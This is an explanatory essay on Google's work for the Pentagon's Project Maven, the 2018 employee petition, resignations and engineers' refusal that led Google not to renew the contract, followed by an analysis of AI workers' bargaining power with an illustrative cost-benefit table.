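# The Project Maven Protests and Employee Refusal as a Means of Restraining AI

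## What Project Maven was and what Google did for it

Project Maven is a programme of the US Defense Department that began in April 2017. It first used machine learning to find objects in drone video and later grew into a targeting system. Google worked on it as a subcontractor from late 2017 until March 2019. Most of Google's employees learned of the work only in early 2018. Nearly 5,000 of them eventually signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it, and in June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract, as Kowitt recounts in *Inside Google's Civil War* (2019). The episode bears on whether the people who build AI can restrain its use by objecting to the work or refusing to do it. Answering that question has to start with what the work was, which the two sides never agreed on.

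### More video than anyone could watch

By 2017 American drones were filming far more than the military's analysts could look at. Allen (2017), a national security researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the output of a single drone at many terabytes a day. A team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of it, and nobody ever looked at most of the rest. Much of the analysts' work consisted of watching a screen, counting cars or people, and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Air Force officer who directed Maven, told a conference that year that adding 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

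Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven with a memo dated 26 April 2017, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He told the team to start with drone video from the campaign against Islamic State and to provide algorithms that would detect objects, classify them and alert analysts. If that went well, the team was to apply similar technology to other areas of defence intelligence.

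Work's memo referred to "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors" without naming China. The evidence that China was the main worry comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the programme in 2026. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she said that the Pentagon feared having to fight China after years of war against enemies it considered unsophisticated, and that Work wanted automation fast enough to stay ahead of such an opponent's thinking. By her account, drone video was a demonstration project. According to Allen's article, which is consistent with this, outside experts had advised the department to start with a narrow, data-rich problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Shanahan hoped that Maven would spread AI through the whole department. Maven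 was therefore both a modest tool and a pilot for something much larger, and people who later argued about it often focused on different roles.

### How the early system worked

Maven used computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, won approval for it with a small demonstration. One of his colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, drawing on Manson's book).

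Most of the early effort to build a working system was human. Before a neural network can recognise a truck from the air, it must be trained on many pictures, taken from different heights and angles and at different resolutions, in which a person has marked the trucks. According to Allen, people labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for Maven's first training sets, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. The immediate aim was to recognise 38 classes of object, Cukor said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

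Engineers then trained the network by running it over the labelled pictures repeatedly while software adjusted its internal settings until its answers matched the labels. The Pentagon's existing computers were nearly useless for this, so Maven's team built its own clusters of graphics processors. The trained detector processed new footage frame by frame and marked the objects it detected on the analyst's screen. The analyst decided whether each mark was right and whether it mattered. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

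Accounts of how well this went differ. Allen reported that the first algorithms reached analysts in early December 2017, for missions against Islamic State, and that military users praised them strongly. Manson heard a different story. She told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first algorithms went to Somalia, and that their marks flickered on and off because the software judged every frame separately. It also marked everything, and the analysts soon stopped using it. Kraus writes that even after a Maven contractor helped them get some use out of it, more than half of its detections were wrong. Manson's version deserves more weight because she interviewed hundreds of people years afterwards, while Allen wrote within weeks of the first use. If she is right, the tool that Google's employees fought over in 2018 was still crude, and their stronger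 argument was about what it would become.

### What Google supplied, and for how much

Manson told Hendrix that Cukor regarded Google as the best in the world. Cukor approached Google's two AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, without success. Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing and software, was looking for customers and said yes.

The public learned of this in March 2018 from a Gizmodo article by Conger and Cameron, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. A Google spokesperson told them that the company was providing "open source TensorFlow APIs" to help recognise objects in unclassified data. These APIs let programmers use Google's freely available machine-learning software. Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, later called the deal an "image-recognition contract" in an email to staff that The Intercept (2019) obtained.

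Internal documents describe more work than the first description, which leaves the impression that Google handed over a toolkit anybody could have downloaded. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quoted a work timeline on which Google's engineers were developing detection, classification and limited tracking of certain objects, and were improving the user interface with the military. In October 2017 a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would start testing the product in June 2018. The size of the team is uncertain. Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) reported that at least 10 employees worked on the project, while according to the timeline Shanahan met 50 team members on a single visit.

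According to Manson, Cukor wanted Google to provide detection algorithms and a map display on which an officer could see what the algorithms had found, a kind of "Google Earth for war". Google seems to have encouraged him. Quartz, citing emails that Gizmodo had obtained, reported that the company pitched a surveillance tool that would let users click on a building to see everything associated with it, and monitor vehicles and crowds across a whole city. Google never gave Cukor the map, but Kraus writes that its algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019.

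Google had no direct contract with the Pentagon. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) reports that the deal ran through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Northern Virginia, which hid Google's part from the public. Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, told colleagues that the terms also ruled out press releases without mutual consent. The agreement dated from September 2017 and ran for 18 months, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

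Reports of its value differ, partly because they measure different things:

- **$9 million.** Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, gave this figure to employees at a meeting in 2018 and said that it was "only" that much. The Intercept took her words from the *New York Times*.
- **$15 million.** Black gave this as Google's share over 18 months, in an email of September 2017 that The Intercept obtained.
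- **$25 million to $30 million.** This was Black's figure, in the same email, for the total deal.
- **$250 million a year.** Black expected spending to reach this level as the programme grew. The Intercept read it as Google's expected revenue, though her wording could equally refer to the Pentagon's budget for Maven as a whole.

The $15 million figure is the best supported of these as the price of Google's own work, because it comes from someone who was selling that work and writing to colleagues at the time. Greene's lower figure remains unexplained. Either sum was small for Google, and the project was attractive because of what might follow. Black called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, for which the department was planning a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. She added that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she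 considered "priceless".

### The dispute over "non-offensive" use

Google's spokesperson told Gizmodo that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". Greene assured worried employees that it would not operate or fly drones or launch weapons. Firstpost reported that executives also argued that it would help save lives. In their letter to Pichai, which IT-Online (2018) printed, the employees answered that Greene's assurances excluded only "a narrow set of direct applications".

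Greene's assurances and the employees' answer are compatible because they concern different steps in a drone strike. Somebody has to find an object, identify it, decide whether to attack it, and fire. Maven's early software found objects and guessed what they were. This is decision support, meaning that the software gives information to a person, who then decides. An autonomous weapon carries out every step alone. In her conversation with Bateman, Manson described one as a drone that flies to a target by itself, identifies it and releases a weapon. Maven was not an autonomous weapon in 2017, and Cukor said publicly that July that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

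This does not mean that the work was non-offensive. Even Allen, who admired the programme, granted that drone footage can help establish whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked. The Intercept described the purpose of Google's team as helping analysts to "better target bombing strikes" against Islamic State. In an open letter supporting the employees, a group of academics pointed to signature strikes, in a passage reproduced in a student petition on MoveOn. In these strikes, the United States attacked people it had picked out by probabilities drawn from long-range surveillance footage, without knowing what they had actually done. Because the footage is the evidence for such a strike, a tool that finds and follows people in it helps determine who is killed, even if a human gives the order.

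The academics also warned, in a line quoted by Entrepreneur, that the world was "just a short step" from drones that kill without human supervision. This was the weaker argument, since Manson told Bateman in March 2026 that the Pentagon was still struggling to make automatic target recognition work on autonomous drones. But the critics were largely right about the programme's intentions. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to target people and objects with the help of AI. It is unclear how much of this Google's executives knew, but they did foresee how the deal would look. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned colleagues of what might happen if the media took up the theme that Google was secretly building AI weapons.

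Employees and the public could not check Google's "non-offensive" claim against the contract. According to The Intercept (2019), when a reporter requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act, the Pentagon found 5,000 relevant pages and withheld them all, saying they contained "critical infrastructure security information".

### Google as a workplace before 2018

Few large companies gave employees as many ways to argue internally as Google did. Kowitt found that it had tens of thousands of internal mailing lists and message boards, on everything from engineering to cats, so news of a project could travel far beyond the team building it. Anybody could question senior management at TGIF, the weekly all-hands meeting. A former employee who joined in 2015 recalls in Big Technology that everyone attended. The founders had encouraged staff to challenge authority, and the company's motto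 was "Don't be evil". Paul Buchheit, the engineer credited with the phrase, told Kowitt that any employee was entitled to ask whether a project met that standard.

Employees were used to petitioning management, and sometimes they won. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, led a campaign against a rule that made people use their real names on Google Plus, the company's social network. She convinced executives that the rule would expose the most vulnerable users to abuse, and they dropped it. Such disputes stayed inside the company, and anyone who spoke to the press without permission became, in her words, "a pariah".

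These employees had also not joined a defence contractor. Google had historically avoided most military work, as Fortune noted, whereas Amazon was open about its own. Many staff lived outside the United States, and Kowitt heard that appeals to support "our" military did not always move them. In the passage of the 2018 letter that Common Dreams (2018) quotes, employees wrote that Google's history, its motto and its reach into the lives of billions of users set it apart from Microsoft and Amazon, whatever those companies were doing for the Pentagon. It is less clear how widely the rest of the workforce shared this view. Google told Kowitt that its activists were a small but vocal group.

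An employee who objects to a project has three main options. **Voice** means trying to change the employer's conduct from inside, by petition, argument or collective bargaining, as Fong-Jones did in her campaign over real names. **Exit** means leaving, or credibly threatening to leave. Laura Nolan, a Google engineer in Ireland, resigned over Maven; she said her work would have enabled its later stages. **Refusal of work** means staying in the job but declining a particular task or project, as Nolan would have done if she had stayed and turned down only the tasks that served Maven. Google's lists and weekly meetings made voice easy, but employees had no vote on which contracts the company signed.

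## How the 2018 protest unfolded, from leak to non-renewal

### Objections before the leak

Employees were objecting to Maven months before the press knew of it. Tarnoff, a tech worker and writer, interviewed one of the protest's organisers, who used the pseudonym Kim. Kim said that some people objected as soon as Google signed the contract in September 2017, and that by January 2018 at least a dozen teams knew about the project. Employees from the cloud division, the communications staff, Google Brain and DeepMind took their concerns to Diane Greene and to the company's human resources and ethics compliance teams. Those teams dismissed the concerns. Kowitt also found that several senior engineers were raising objections internally before most of the company had heard of Maven.

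Raising concerns through orderly channels had failed, so the objectors decided to tell their coworkers. In late February, without permission, they described the project and their worries in a post on Google's internal social network. Kim said the reaction was strongly against Maven. Greene joined the discussion to insist that the work was strictly non-offensive, and employees argued with her in the comments.

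### The engineers who declined to build the air gap

Sometime in the first half of 2018, a smaller group went further than arguing. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reported that influential software engineers in the cloud division, whom colleagues called the "Group of Nine", had surprised their superiors by declining to work on a security feature called an air gap. They did not think their employer should be helping the government wage war. Cloud companies normally keep many customers' data on shared machines, while an air gap physically separates one customer's computers from the rest of the network. National security agencies like this arrangement. Amazon and Microsoft offered it and could hold classified data, but Google could not.

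The report rests on four current and former employees, all anonymous, who would not name the engineers. Google declined to comment. One source said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the objections and postponed the feature. Another said only that the group had reduced its scope. The refusal is credible, since four sources described it and Google did not deny it, but its result is less certain. Bloomberg could not establish whether Google had dropped the feature or still planned to build it, and noted that the work was not very difficult, so other engineers could easily have done it. Hölzle's reported response would fit his earlier conduct. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance in 2013, several engineers threatened to resign over Google's alleged part in it, and a former executive who was in the room said that Hölzle backed them.

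This is the clearest refusal of work in the story, and a senior executive apparently gave way, at least for a time. But the nine obstructed the classified work that Google hoped to win next. Their task was not part of Maven, which Google said involved only unclassified data.

Bloomberg's sources also called the boycott a catalyst for the larger protests. Like-minded staff admired the nine, and word of their refusal spread around the company. But Kim gave Tarnoff a detailed account of how the campaign began and never mentioned the nine. The refusal probably encouraged people who already opposed Maven, but there is little evidence that it started the campaign.

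### The press reports and the letter to Pichai

Conger and Cameron made the project public on 6 March 2018, a week after it became widely discussed inside Google. Their sources were employees who did not have permission to speak to the press. Google confirmed its part the same day to Vanian (2018), in *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*. The company now had to defend Maven to outsiders as well as to its own staff. Its spokesperson's first statements included a promise, important later, that Google was developing "policies and safeguards" for the military use of machine learning.

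By then the employees' letter to Sundar Pichai was probably already circulating. Tarnoff, in *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, dates it to February. Kim remembered that it was posted the day before an all-hands meeting, which Kowitt places in March. Both accounts can be right if the letter appeared in the last days of February.

In the text printed by IT-Online, the signers demanded that Pichai cancel Maven immediately and "draft, publicise, and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The second demand was much larger, since Maven was one small contract and a permanent ban would have ruled out a whole line of business.

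The signers objected partly on moral grounds, writing that Google could not hand responsibility for its technologies to third parties. They also argued that the contract would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" by putting the company in the same class as Palantir, Raytheon and General Dynamics. Executives who had no qualms about drones might still worry about recruitment, and the signers could help make that prediction come true.

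About 100 people signed on the first night, Kim said, and the total reached 1,000 in less than a day. At the all-hands meeting that followed, Greene made a statement that Kim thought was unprepared. During questions, a woman said she had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work, and asked what voice employees had apart from a question-and-answer session. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that being allowed to ask the question was the voice she had, and that very few companies would permit it. Kim conceded that he was right about other companies, but employees reacted badly to the answer. Another 500 or 600 people signed that day and 1,000 more the next.

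By those figures, which come from one organiser's memory, the letter had roughly 2,600 signatures within about two days of appearing. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018), which made the letter public on 4 April, gives a more reliable figure of more than 3,100 signers, including dozens of senior engineers. Well over half of the eventual signers had therefore joined while the letter was still internal, before press coverage enlarged the protest.

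After the meeting the campaign had no single leadership. Employees in offices from Mountain View to Zurich started their own projects and kept in touch through a mailing list for signers. One group recorded who had resigned over Maven, and another collected press coverage. A third submitted questions about Maven to every all-hands meeting and got colleagues to upvote them so that executives had to answer. A fourth made daily jokes about the project on Google's internal meme site. Kim claimed that management began using the memes to measure how much staff were talking about Maven. In April the Tech Workers Coalition added a public petition that asked Google to drop Maven and other companies, including Amazon and IBM, to refuse all Pentagon work.

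### Greene's defence of the contract

Management responded mostly by holding three two-hour meetings for the American, European and Asian offices, which any employee could attend. Kim had never before seen the company open a high-level decision to everyone. An attendee told Gizmodo (2018) that the meetings included speakers on both sides. Executives said that the ethics were complicated, that they were writing principles to settle what was acceptable, and that the business could not stop in the meantime. Kim recalled an employee of 13 years telling the executives that she no longer trusted them.

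Greene made management's first real concession in the second week of April, a month before the resignations made news. She told a town hall that Google was drafting ethical principles and would not sign up for more work on Maven or similar projects until it had them. This did not change the existing contract, though she said she was sorry the company had taken it without such principles. *Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) relayed her remarks from the trade publication Defense One.

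The same Defense One article did Greene a lot of harm. It quoted a senior defence official who called Maven a "pathfinder" that could lead to further work for Google at the Pentagon. Employees were already worried about one such prospect, the planned $10 billion Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) cloud contract. Kim said that executives had presented Maven as a one-off, unconnected with any wider collaboration, and that the article hit the company like a bombshell.

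### The May resignations and the academics' letter

On 14 May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning in protest. Some objected to using algorithms in potentially lethal work, and others to any military work at all. Several complained that executives had become less open and less willing to listen. Besides Maven, some cited Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its handling of diversity. Many wrote down their reasons in a document that circulated inside the company. One said that leaving was the strongest statement available. Gizmodo called the departures the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

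Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who had joined Google in 2011, had already left in April. He told Bloomberg that management had communicated poorly about the contract and the military's use of Google's software, then seemed surprised that staff found it so controversial.

Tarnoff later wrote that "dozens" resigned, but reporters at the time counted about 12. The Intercept reported "nearly a dozen" on 1 June, and Fortune "at least a dozen" a day later. More people may have left afterwards, but about a dozen is the safer figure for resignations before Google made its decision. In mid-May, Gizmodo judged that the pressure had done little to sway the company. It also noted that if Google really was supplying only open-source software, the military could go on using it whether or not Google took the money, which made the employees' position awkward.

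Academics joined in at the same time. Peter Asaro, Lilly Irani and Lucy Suchman wrote an open letter of support, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against autonomous weapons. They went further than the employees, asking Google to end the Maven contract, commit to developing no military technology, keep users' personal data out of military operations, and support an international ban on autonomous weapons. The demand about personal data was new. Google held the email, photographs and calendars of people around the world, and the academics feared that someone might one day combine these with military surveillance to choose targets.

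The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in neural networks, and Terry Winograd, who had supervised the Google founder Larry Page at Stanford. Kim thought the letter had a "massive effect", especially on Fei-Fei Li, also a Stanford professor. That is an organiser's impression, and Li had already been worried about Maven's image since the previous September.

Published counts of the employees and academics who signed vary widely, mostly because reporters took them on different days. The academics' letter cites "3100+" Google employees, the figure from early April, although nearly 4,000 had signed by the time the letter came out. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* gives the number of academics who had signed on the day their letter was released.

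| Date | Google employees | Academics | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2018 | over 3,100 | – | Shane and Wakabayashi |
| 14 May 2018 | nearly 4,000 | more than 90 | Gizmodo; Stanford CIS |
| 1–2 June 2018 | over 4,000 | more than 700 | Fortune; The Intercept |
| 25 June 2018 | – | 1,179 | ICRAC |
| Final total | nearly 5,000 | – | Kowitt |

More than 400 of the academics may therefore have signed after Google announced its decision. The letter did draw over 1,000 signatures, but that total overstates the outside pressure on Google in May.

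### What Google conceded on 1 June

On Thursday 31 May The Intercept published the sales team's emails about the expected growth of the work. It also reported that the Pentagon had put another $100 million into Maven a month after the story first broke. The next morning Greene spoke to the cloud division at its weekly meeting, which staff called the Weather Report. "We've always said this was an 18-month contract," she told them, so it would end in March 2019, and "there will be no follow-on to Maven." The campaigners were astonished. Kim said some of them had been losing heart.

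The concession gave employees only part of what their letter asked for. They had asked Google to cancel Maven at once, but Google kept working on it for the remaining nine months of the contract. Kim was still calling for immediate cancellation after the announcement. Several people who knew of the decision told The Intercept that Google had also made no promise to avoid other military contracts involving AI. The AI Principles, which Google published a week later, ruled out weapons but still allowed the company to sell to the military.

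Google did not break with Maven completely. In a March 2019 email obtained by The Intercept, Kent Walker told staff that an unnamed technology company was taking over the work and would run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, though without Google's AI services. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. Walker also wrote that Google was still exploring military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

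Google had handled military contracts like this before. When it bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2013, it honoured the firm's existing Pentagon contracts and said it would seek no new ones, as Meyer recalled. Letting a contract run out avoids a breach and spares the customer a sudden loss. It also meant that Google gave up fairly little in its June 2018 concession.

### What explains the decision

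Google's leaders gave two explanations for not renewing the contract. On 1 June Greene said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today, according to the Gizmodo report reproduced in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). She added that Google had taken the contract when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. At a conference later that year, Pichai said, "We don't run the company by referendum," and explained that he had listened to the people actually building AI.

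These explanations differ less than they seem to. Pichai denied that the number of signatures had settled the matter, but the AI builders he says he listened to were presumably employees too, and the protest had support in Google's AI teams from the beginning. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) described the decision as an attempt to prevent a staff rebellion.

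The petition is the employee action most likely to have started Google's retreat. It came early and involved far more people than anything else the employees did, and Greene's promise of principles followed within weeks. Its 4,000 signers were about 5 per cent of Google's full-time staff. Michael Brown, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, complained in 2021 that the protesters were outnumbered by the company's military veterans and their family members. He said a well-organised minority had caught managers "flat-footed" and begun to dictate an agenda that management did not fully share (Fortune, 2021). Brown had an interest in making the protest look unrepresentative, but his account supports the organisers' belief that coordination mattered more than numbers.

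The evidence for press coverage as a cause is almost as strong, and the best of it is an email Greene sent to staff on 8 June. She admitted that the $9 million figure she had given them for the contract was wrong, and wrote that she had not corrected it earlier because the correction would have leaked and started another "press cycle". Fear of press coverage was therefore already affecting what the head of Google Cloud told her employees. This pressure is hard to separate from the petition, because reporters got their material from employees, who then raised what reporters had found at the next all-hands meeting.

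Google seems to have been retreating before the leaked sales emails appeared. Earlier that week it had told the *New York Times* that its draft principles excluded the use of AI in weaponry, though this did not commit it to leaving Maven, which it had always called non-offensive. The emails may have hastened Greene's announcement, which came the day after they appeared. Kim believed that exposing management's false statements, including those about the contract's value, had hurt management as much as anything else the campaigners did, and that damage had been building since April.

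Only timing connects the resignations to Google's decision not to renew Maven, which it announced 18 days after they became public. Losing a dozen of its roughly 80,000 employees did Google no direct harm. But the departures made the letter's warning about talent more believable, and Tarnoff argues that the campaign's force came from management's fear of bad morale. The engineers' refusal explains the Maven decision least, because it was aimed at other contracts. The petition and the press coverage together deserve most of the credit.

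### The withdrawal from JEDI

On 8 October 2018, four days before bids were due, Google announced that it would not compete for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract several hundred times larger than Maven. Its statement, quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing race*, gave two reasons. Google "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles, and parts of the contract lay outside its current government certifications. The company also objected to the Pentagon's plan to use a single supplier, and said it would have bid for portions of the work if several suppliers could have shared it.

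The certifications were a serious obstacle for Google, which was approved to handle government data at the "moderate" level of security, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearance, as Firstpost noted. Competitors also believed that the Pentagon had written its requirements with Amazon in mind. Google would therefore probably have lost the contest, so it gave up little by withdrawing on ethical grounds. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, found it unclear why the company had waited until the last week. Some people asked why the same principles did not stop Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China.

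Google's ethical reason may have been sincere. Pentagon officials described JEDI as a springboard for military systems not yet developed, and the winner might have had little say over their use. Under a divided contract, Google could have chosen only the work its principles allowed. But Google was still seeking defence work. Pichai had met senior defence officials only the week before to ease tensions over Maven, and Aileen Black said that Google was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts open to more than one cloud supplier, according to Edwards (2018).

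The Group of Nine may have had more influence over JEDI than over Maven. Bloomberg reported in June that Google might struggle to win parts of JEDI without an air gap and other measures, and in October Google said it lacked the certifications it needed. If the engineers' refusal delayed those certifications, it helped keep Google out. This is a plausible inference, but Google never publicly linked the two.

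Later accounts sometimes overstate what the employees achieved. In 2021, Fortune wrote that thousands of them had "successfully lobbied to kill" the $10 billion plan, but the competition continued after Google left it in 2018.

### The November walkout

The Google walkout of 1 November 2018 was a protest against the company's handling of sexual harassment, though people often mistake it for a protest against Maven. More than 20,000 employees and contractors in 50 cities left their offices that day. A week earlier the *New York Times* had reported that Google gave a departing executive a $90 million exit package despite a misconduct accusation that it considered credible; he disputed the report's accuracy. Some of the same people were involved in both protests. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, helped to organise the walkout and had also taken part in the resistance to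 Maven, as Kowitt records. But Google had announced the end of its Maven work five months before the walkout, and the campaign against Maven had achieved that without a strike or a walkout. Kim, talking to Tarnoff, described strikes as a riskier tactic that employees might try in future.

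## Why the employees had bargaining power, and whether they still do

Google gave way to a petition that about one in twenty of its staff had signed, and nobody had gone on strike. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) explains in detail how so few people could influence such a large company. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, studied campaigns by AI researchers and engineers between 2013 and 2019. He analysed the researchers and engineers as workers bargaining with employers, as experts advising decision-makers, and as one of several parties able to block a change.

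### Five sources of bargaining power

**Bargaining power** is the ability to inflict losses on the other side if it doesn't agree, and to bear one's own losses from not agreeing. Belfield takes this idea from the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, who trace bargaining power to five factors, and applies each factor to AI staff.

The first factor is what the employer sells. Software needs constant maintenance, so a company cannot stockpile it before a dispute as a car maker might stockpile cars. Google also depends on the public using its services, so it is more exposed to public opinion than Palantir, a data-analysis company that relies on large clients. In Maven's case this exposure was indirect, because Google Cloud sells to organisations but shared a brand with the search engine.

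The second factor is the structure of bargaining, which Belfield thinks favors employers. Few tech workers belong to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limit what they can say in public, even after they leave. Their main protections are high pay, which lets many of them live without a salary for a while, and the prospect of a similar job elsewhere.

The third factor is the technology of production, meaning how much the employer's output depends on particular people. AI companies rely on highly skilled staff who are hard to replace, and they cannot operate with only a few of them. The fourth factor, general economic conditions, determines how many replacements are looking for work. Estimates in Belfield's sources of the world's AI talent range from 22,400 to 300,000 people, which is too wide to prove much. Pay is better evidence of scarcity. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that AI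 specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, and that the best-known people received millions.

The last factor is commitment to collective action. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all tech workers. He concludes that every factor except the structure of bargaining favoured AI staff. Some executives agreed that AI researchers were scarce. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said in 2019 that "there aren't enough researchers to go around" and that researchers individually had a lot of power.

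### Researchers as an expert community

Scarcity explains why managers feared losing employees, but not why academics who did not work at Google also had some influence. Belfield explains their influence with the idea of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works and what policy should follow. The standard example is the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.

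According to the political scientist Mai'a Cross, such a community is most persuasive when the issue is prominent and uncertain, and when its members can reach the people who decide. It is also more persuasive if it has respected data, its goals fit the institutions involved, it arrives while the terms of debate are still open, and it is more united and credible than the opposition. Belfield thinks AI researchers met these conditions fairly well. They had access to executives and diplomats, and they were involved early enough to shape the first sets of ethical principles. They were weakest on data, because no army had yet deployed autonomous weapons and so there were no victims to count. He also expected their influence to shrink as the subject became more familiar and more political.

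The clearest case of expert pressure is the April 2018 boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). Fifty researchers pledged to stop collaborating with any part of KAIST because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with Hanwha Systems, a leading South Korean arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons.

The fifty signers of the boycott got an answer quickly, while thousands of Google employees waited months. The boycott threatened all of KAIST over the work of one centre, and a research university has much to lose if foreign colleagues stop working with it. The signers risked little, since none of them had to give up a salary. KAIST could also satisfy them without giving up much, because a promise not to build autonomous weapons is much narrower than a promise not to work with an arms company. Google's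 employees were asking for something closer to the broader promise.

### Employees as a third party with a veto

Belfield's third model, taken from the study of legislatures, is based on veto players, the people or groups whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He counts employees, management and the government as veto players in the American debate over military AI. When he wrote, few prominent American AI organisations were developing autonomous weapons for the government. The government and some managers wanted that to change, and many employees did not. Belfield suspects that the Pentagon and the companies thought they were the only two players and had not prepared for employees to be a third.

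In George Tsebelis's version of the theory, change is harder when there are more veto players, their positions are further apart, and each is more united internally. Belfield concedes that three veto players is not many, but says their positions were far apart and the employees were fairly cohesive.

An important limit of the model is that employees have no formal veto. Google needed their agreement only to the extent that it could not do the work without them, so their power to block work depends on their **replaceability**, meaning how easily another worker, another company or an AI system can do the work they refuse. Employees at one company also cannot stop the government from hiring another.

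The model does, however, explain well what Google's employees won and failed to win. A veto protects whatever arrangement is already in place. The employees failed to get Maven cancelled at once because that would have changed an existing contract, and management could refuse. They succeeded in stopping its renewal because renewing required a new decision, which they could obstruct. By the same logic, employees who object before their company signs a contract are in a much better position than those who find out afterwards.

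### When conceding is the cheaper choice

Management should concede when the expected cost of departures, lost recruits and bad publicity is greater than the combined value of the contract and the future business it opens. The figures below apply this comparison to Google's mid-2018 decision on whether to renew Maven. The reported amounts come from the sales emails and pay reports already described. Amounts marked as assumed are round numbers for illustration.

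| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed contract | $15 million | Reported for Google's share of the first term; assumed to repeat |
| Later Maven business | $250 million a year | Reported forecast, assumed to mean Google's revenue |
| Duration of that business | 5 years | Assumed |
| Chance that renewing secures it | 10% | Assumed |
| Profit margin on all of it | 20% | Assumed |
| Further resignations | 40 | Assumed, 1% of 4,000 signers |
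| Recruits who turn Google down | 20 | Assumed |
| Cost of replacing each person | $400,000 | Assumed, one year's pay at the middle of the 2018 range |
| Damage from bad publicity | $10 million | Assumed |

Renewing the contract would bring Google a profit of $3 million and a 10 per cent chance of later business worth $250 million over five years. That chance is worth $25 million, so the total gain from renewing is $28 million. Replacing 60 people would cost $24 million and publicity would cost another $10 million, for a total of $34 million. Renewing would therefore cost Google $6 million more than it brought in, so Google concedes. The calculation excludes the dozen or so people who had already resigned, because a concession would not have brought them back.

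The next table changes the size of the contract and the cost of replacing each person, and leaves everything else alone.

| Contract value | $200,000 per person | $400,000 per person | $1 million per person | $3 million per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | Renew | Concede | Concede | Concede |
| $100 million | Renew | Renew | Concede | Concede |
| $500 million | Renew | Renew | Renew | Concede |
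| $1 billion | Renew | Renew | Renew | Renew |

For a $15 million contract, the answer changes if replacing a person costs less than $300,000. If replacing a person costs $400,000, the answer changes only if the contract is worth more than $45 million. The dispute over whether Maven was worth $9 million or $15 million to Google therefore doesn't affect the answer, and neither would using the $30 million reported for the whole deal.

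The future business matters far more. If the chance of winning it rises from 10 to 13 per cent, the calculation favours renewal. The calculation also leaves out the $10 billion JEDI cloud contract, which would bring a profit of $2 billion at the same margin. Google should therefore have renewed Maven if doing so improved its odds of winning JEDI by as little as a third of a percentage point, and its sales team believed the two contracts were connected. Since management gave way, it probably either expected the protest to cost much more than $34 million or doubted that Maven would help it win JEDI. Bad publicity is the most likely source of a larger cost, because Google sold advertising worldwide under the same brand.

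The calculation leaves out the risk of setting a precedent. A company that concedes once may face more petitions, and a manager who worries about this will hold out even when a single contract is not worth the trouble.

### What AI workers think of military work

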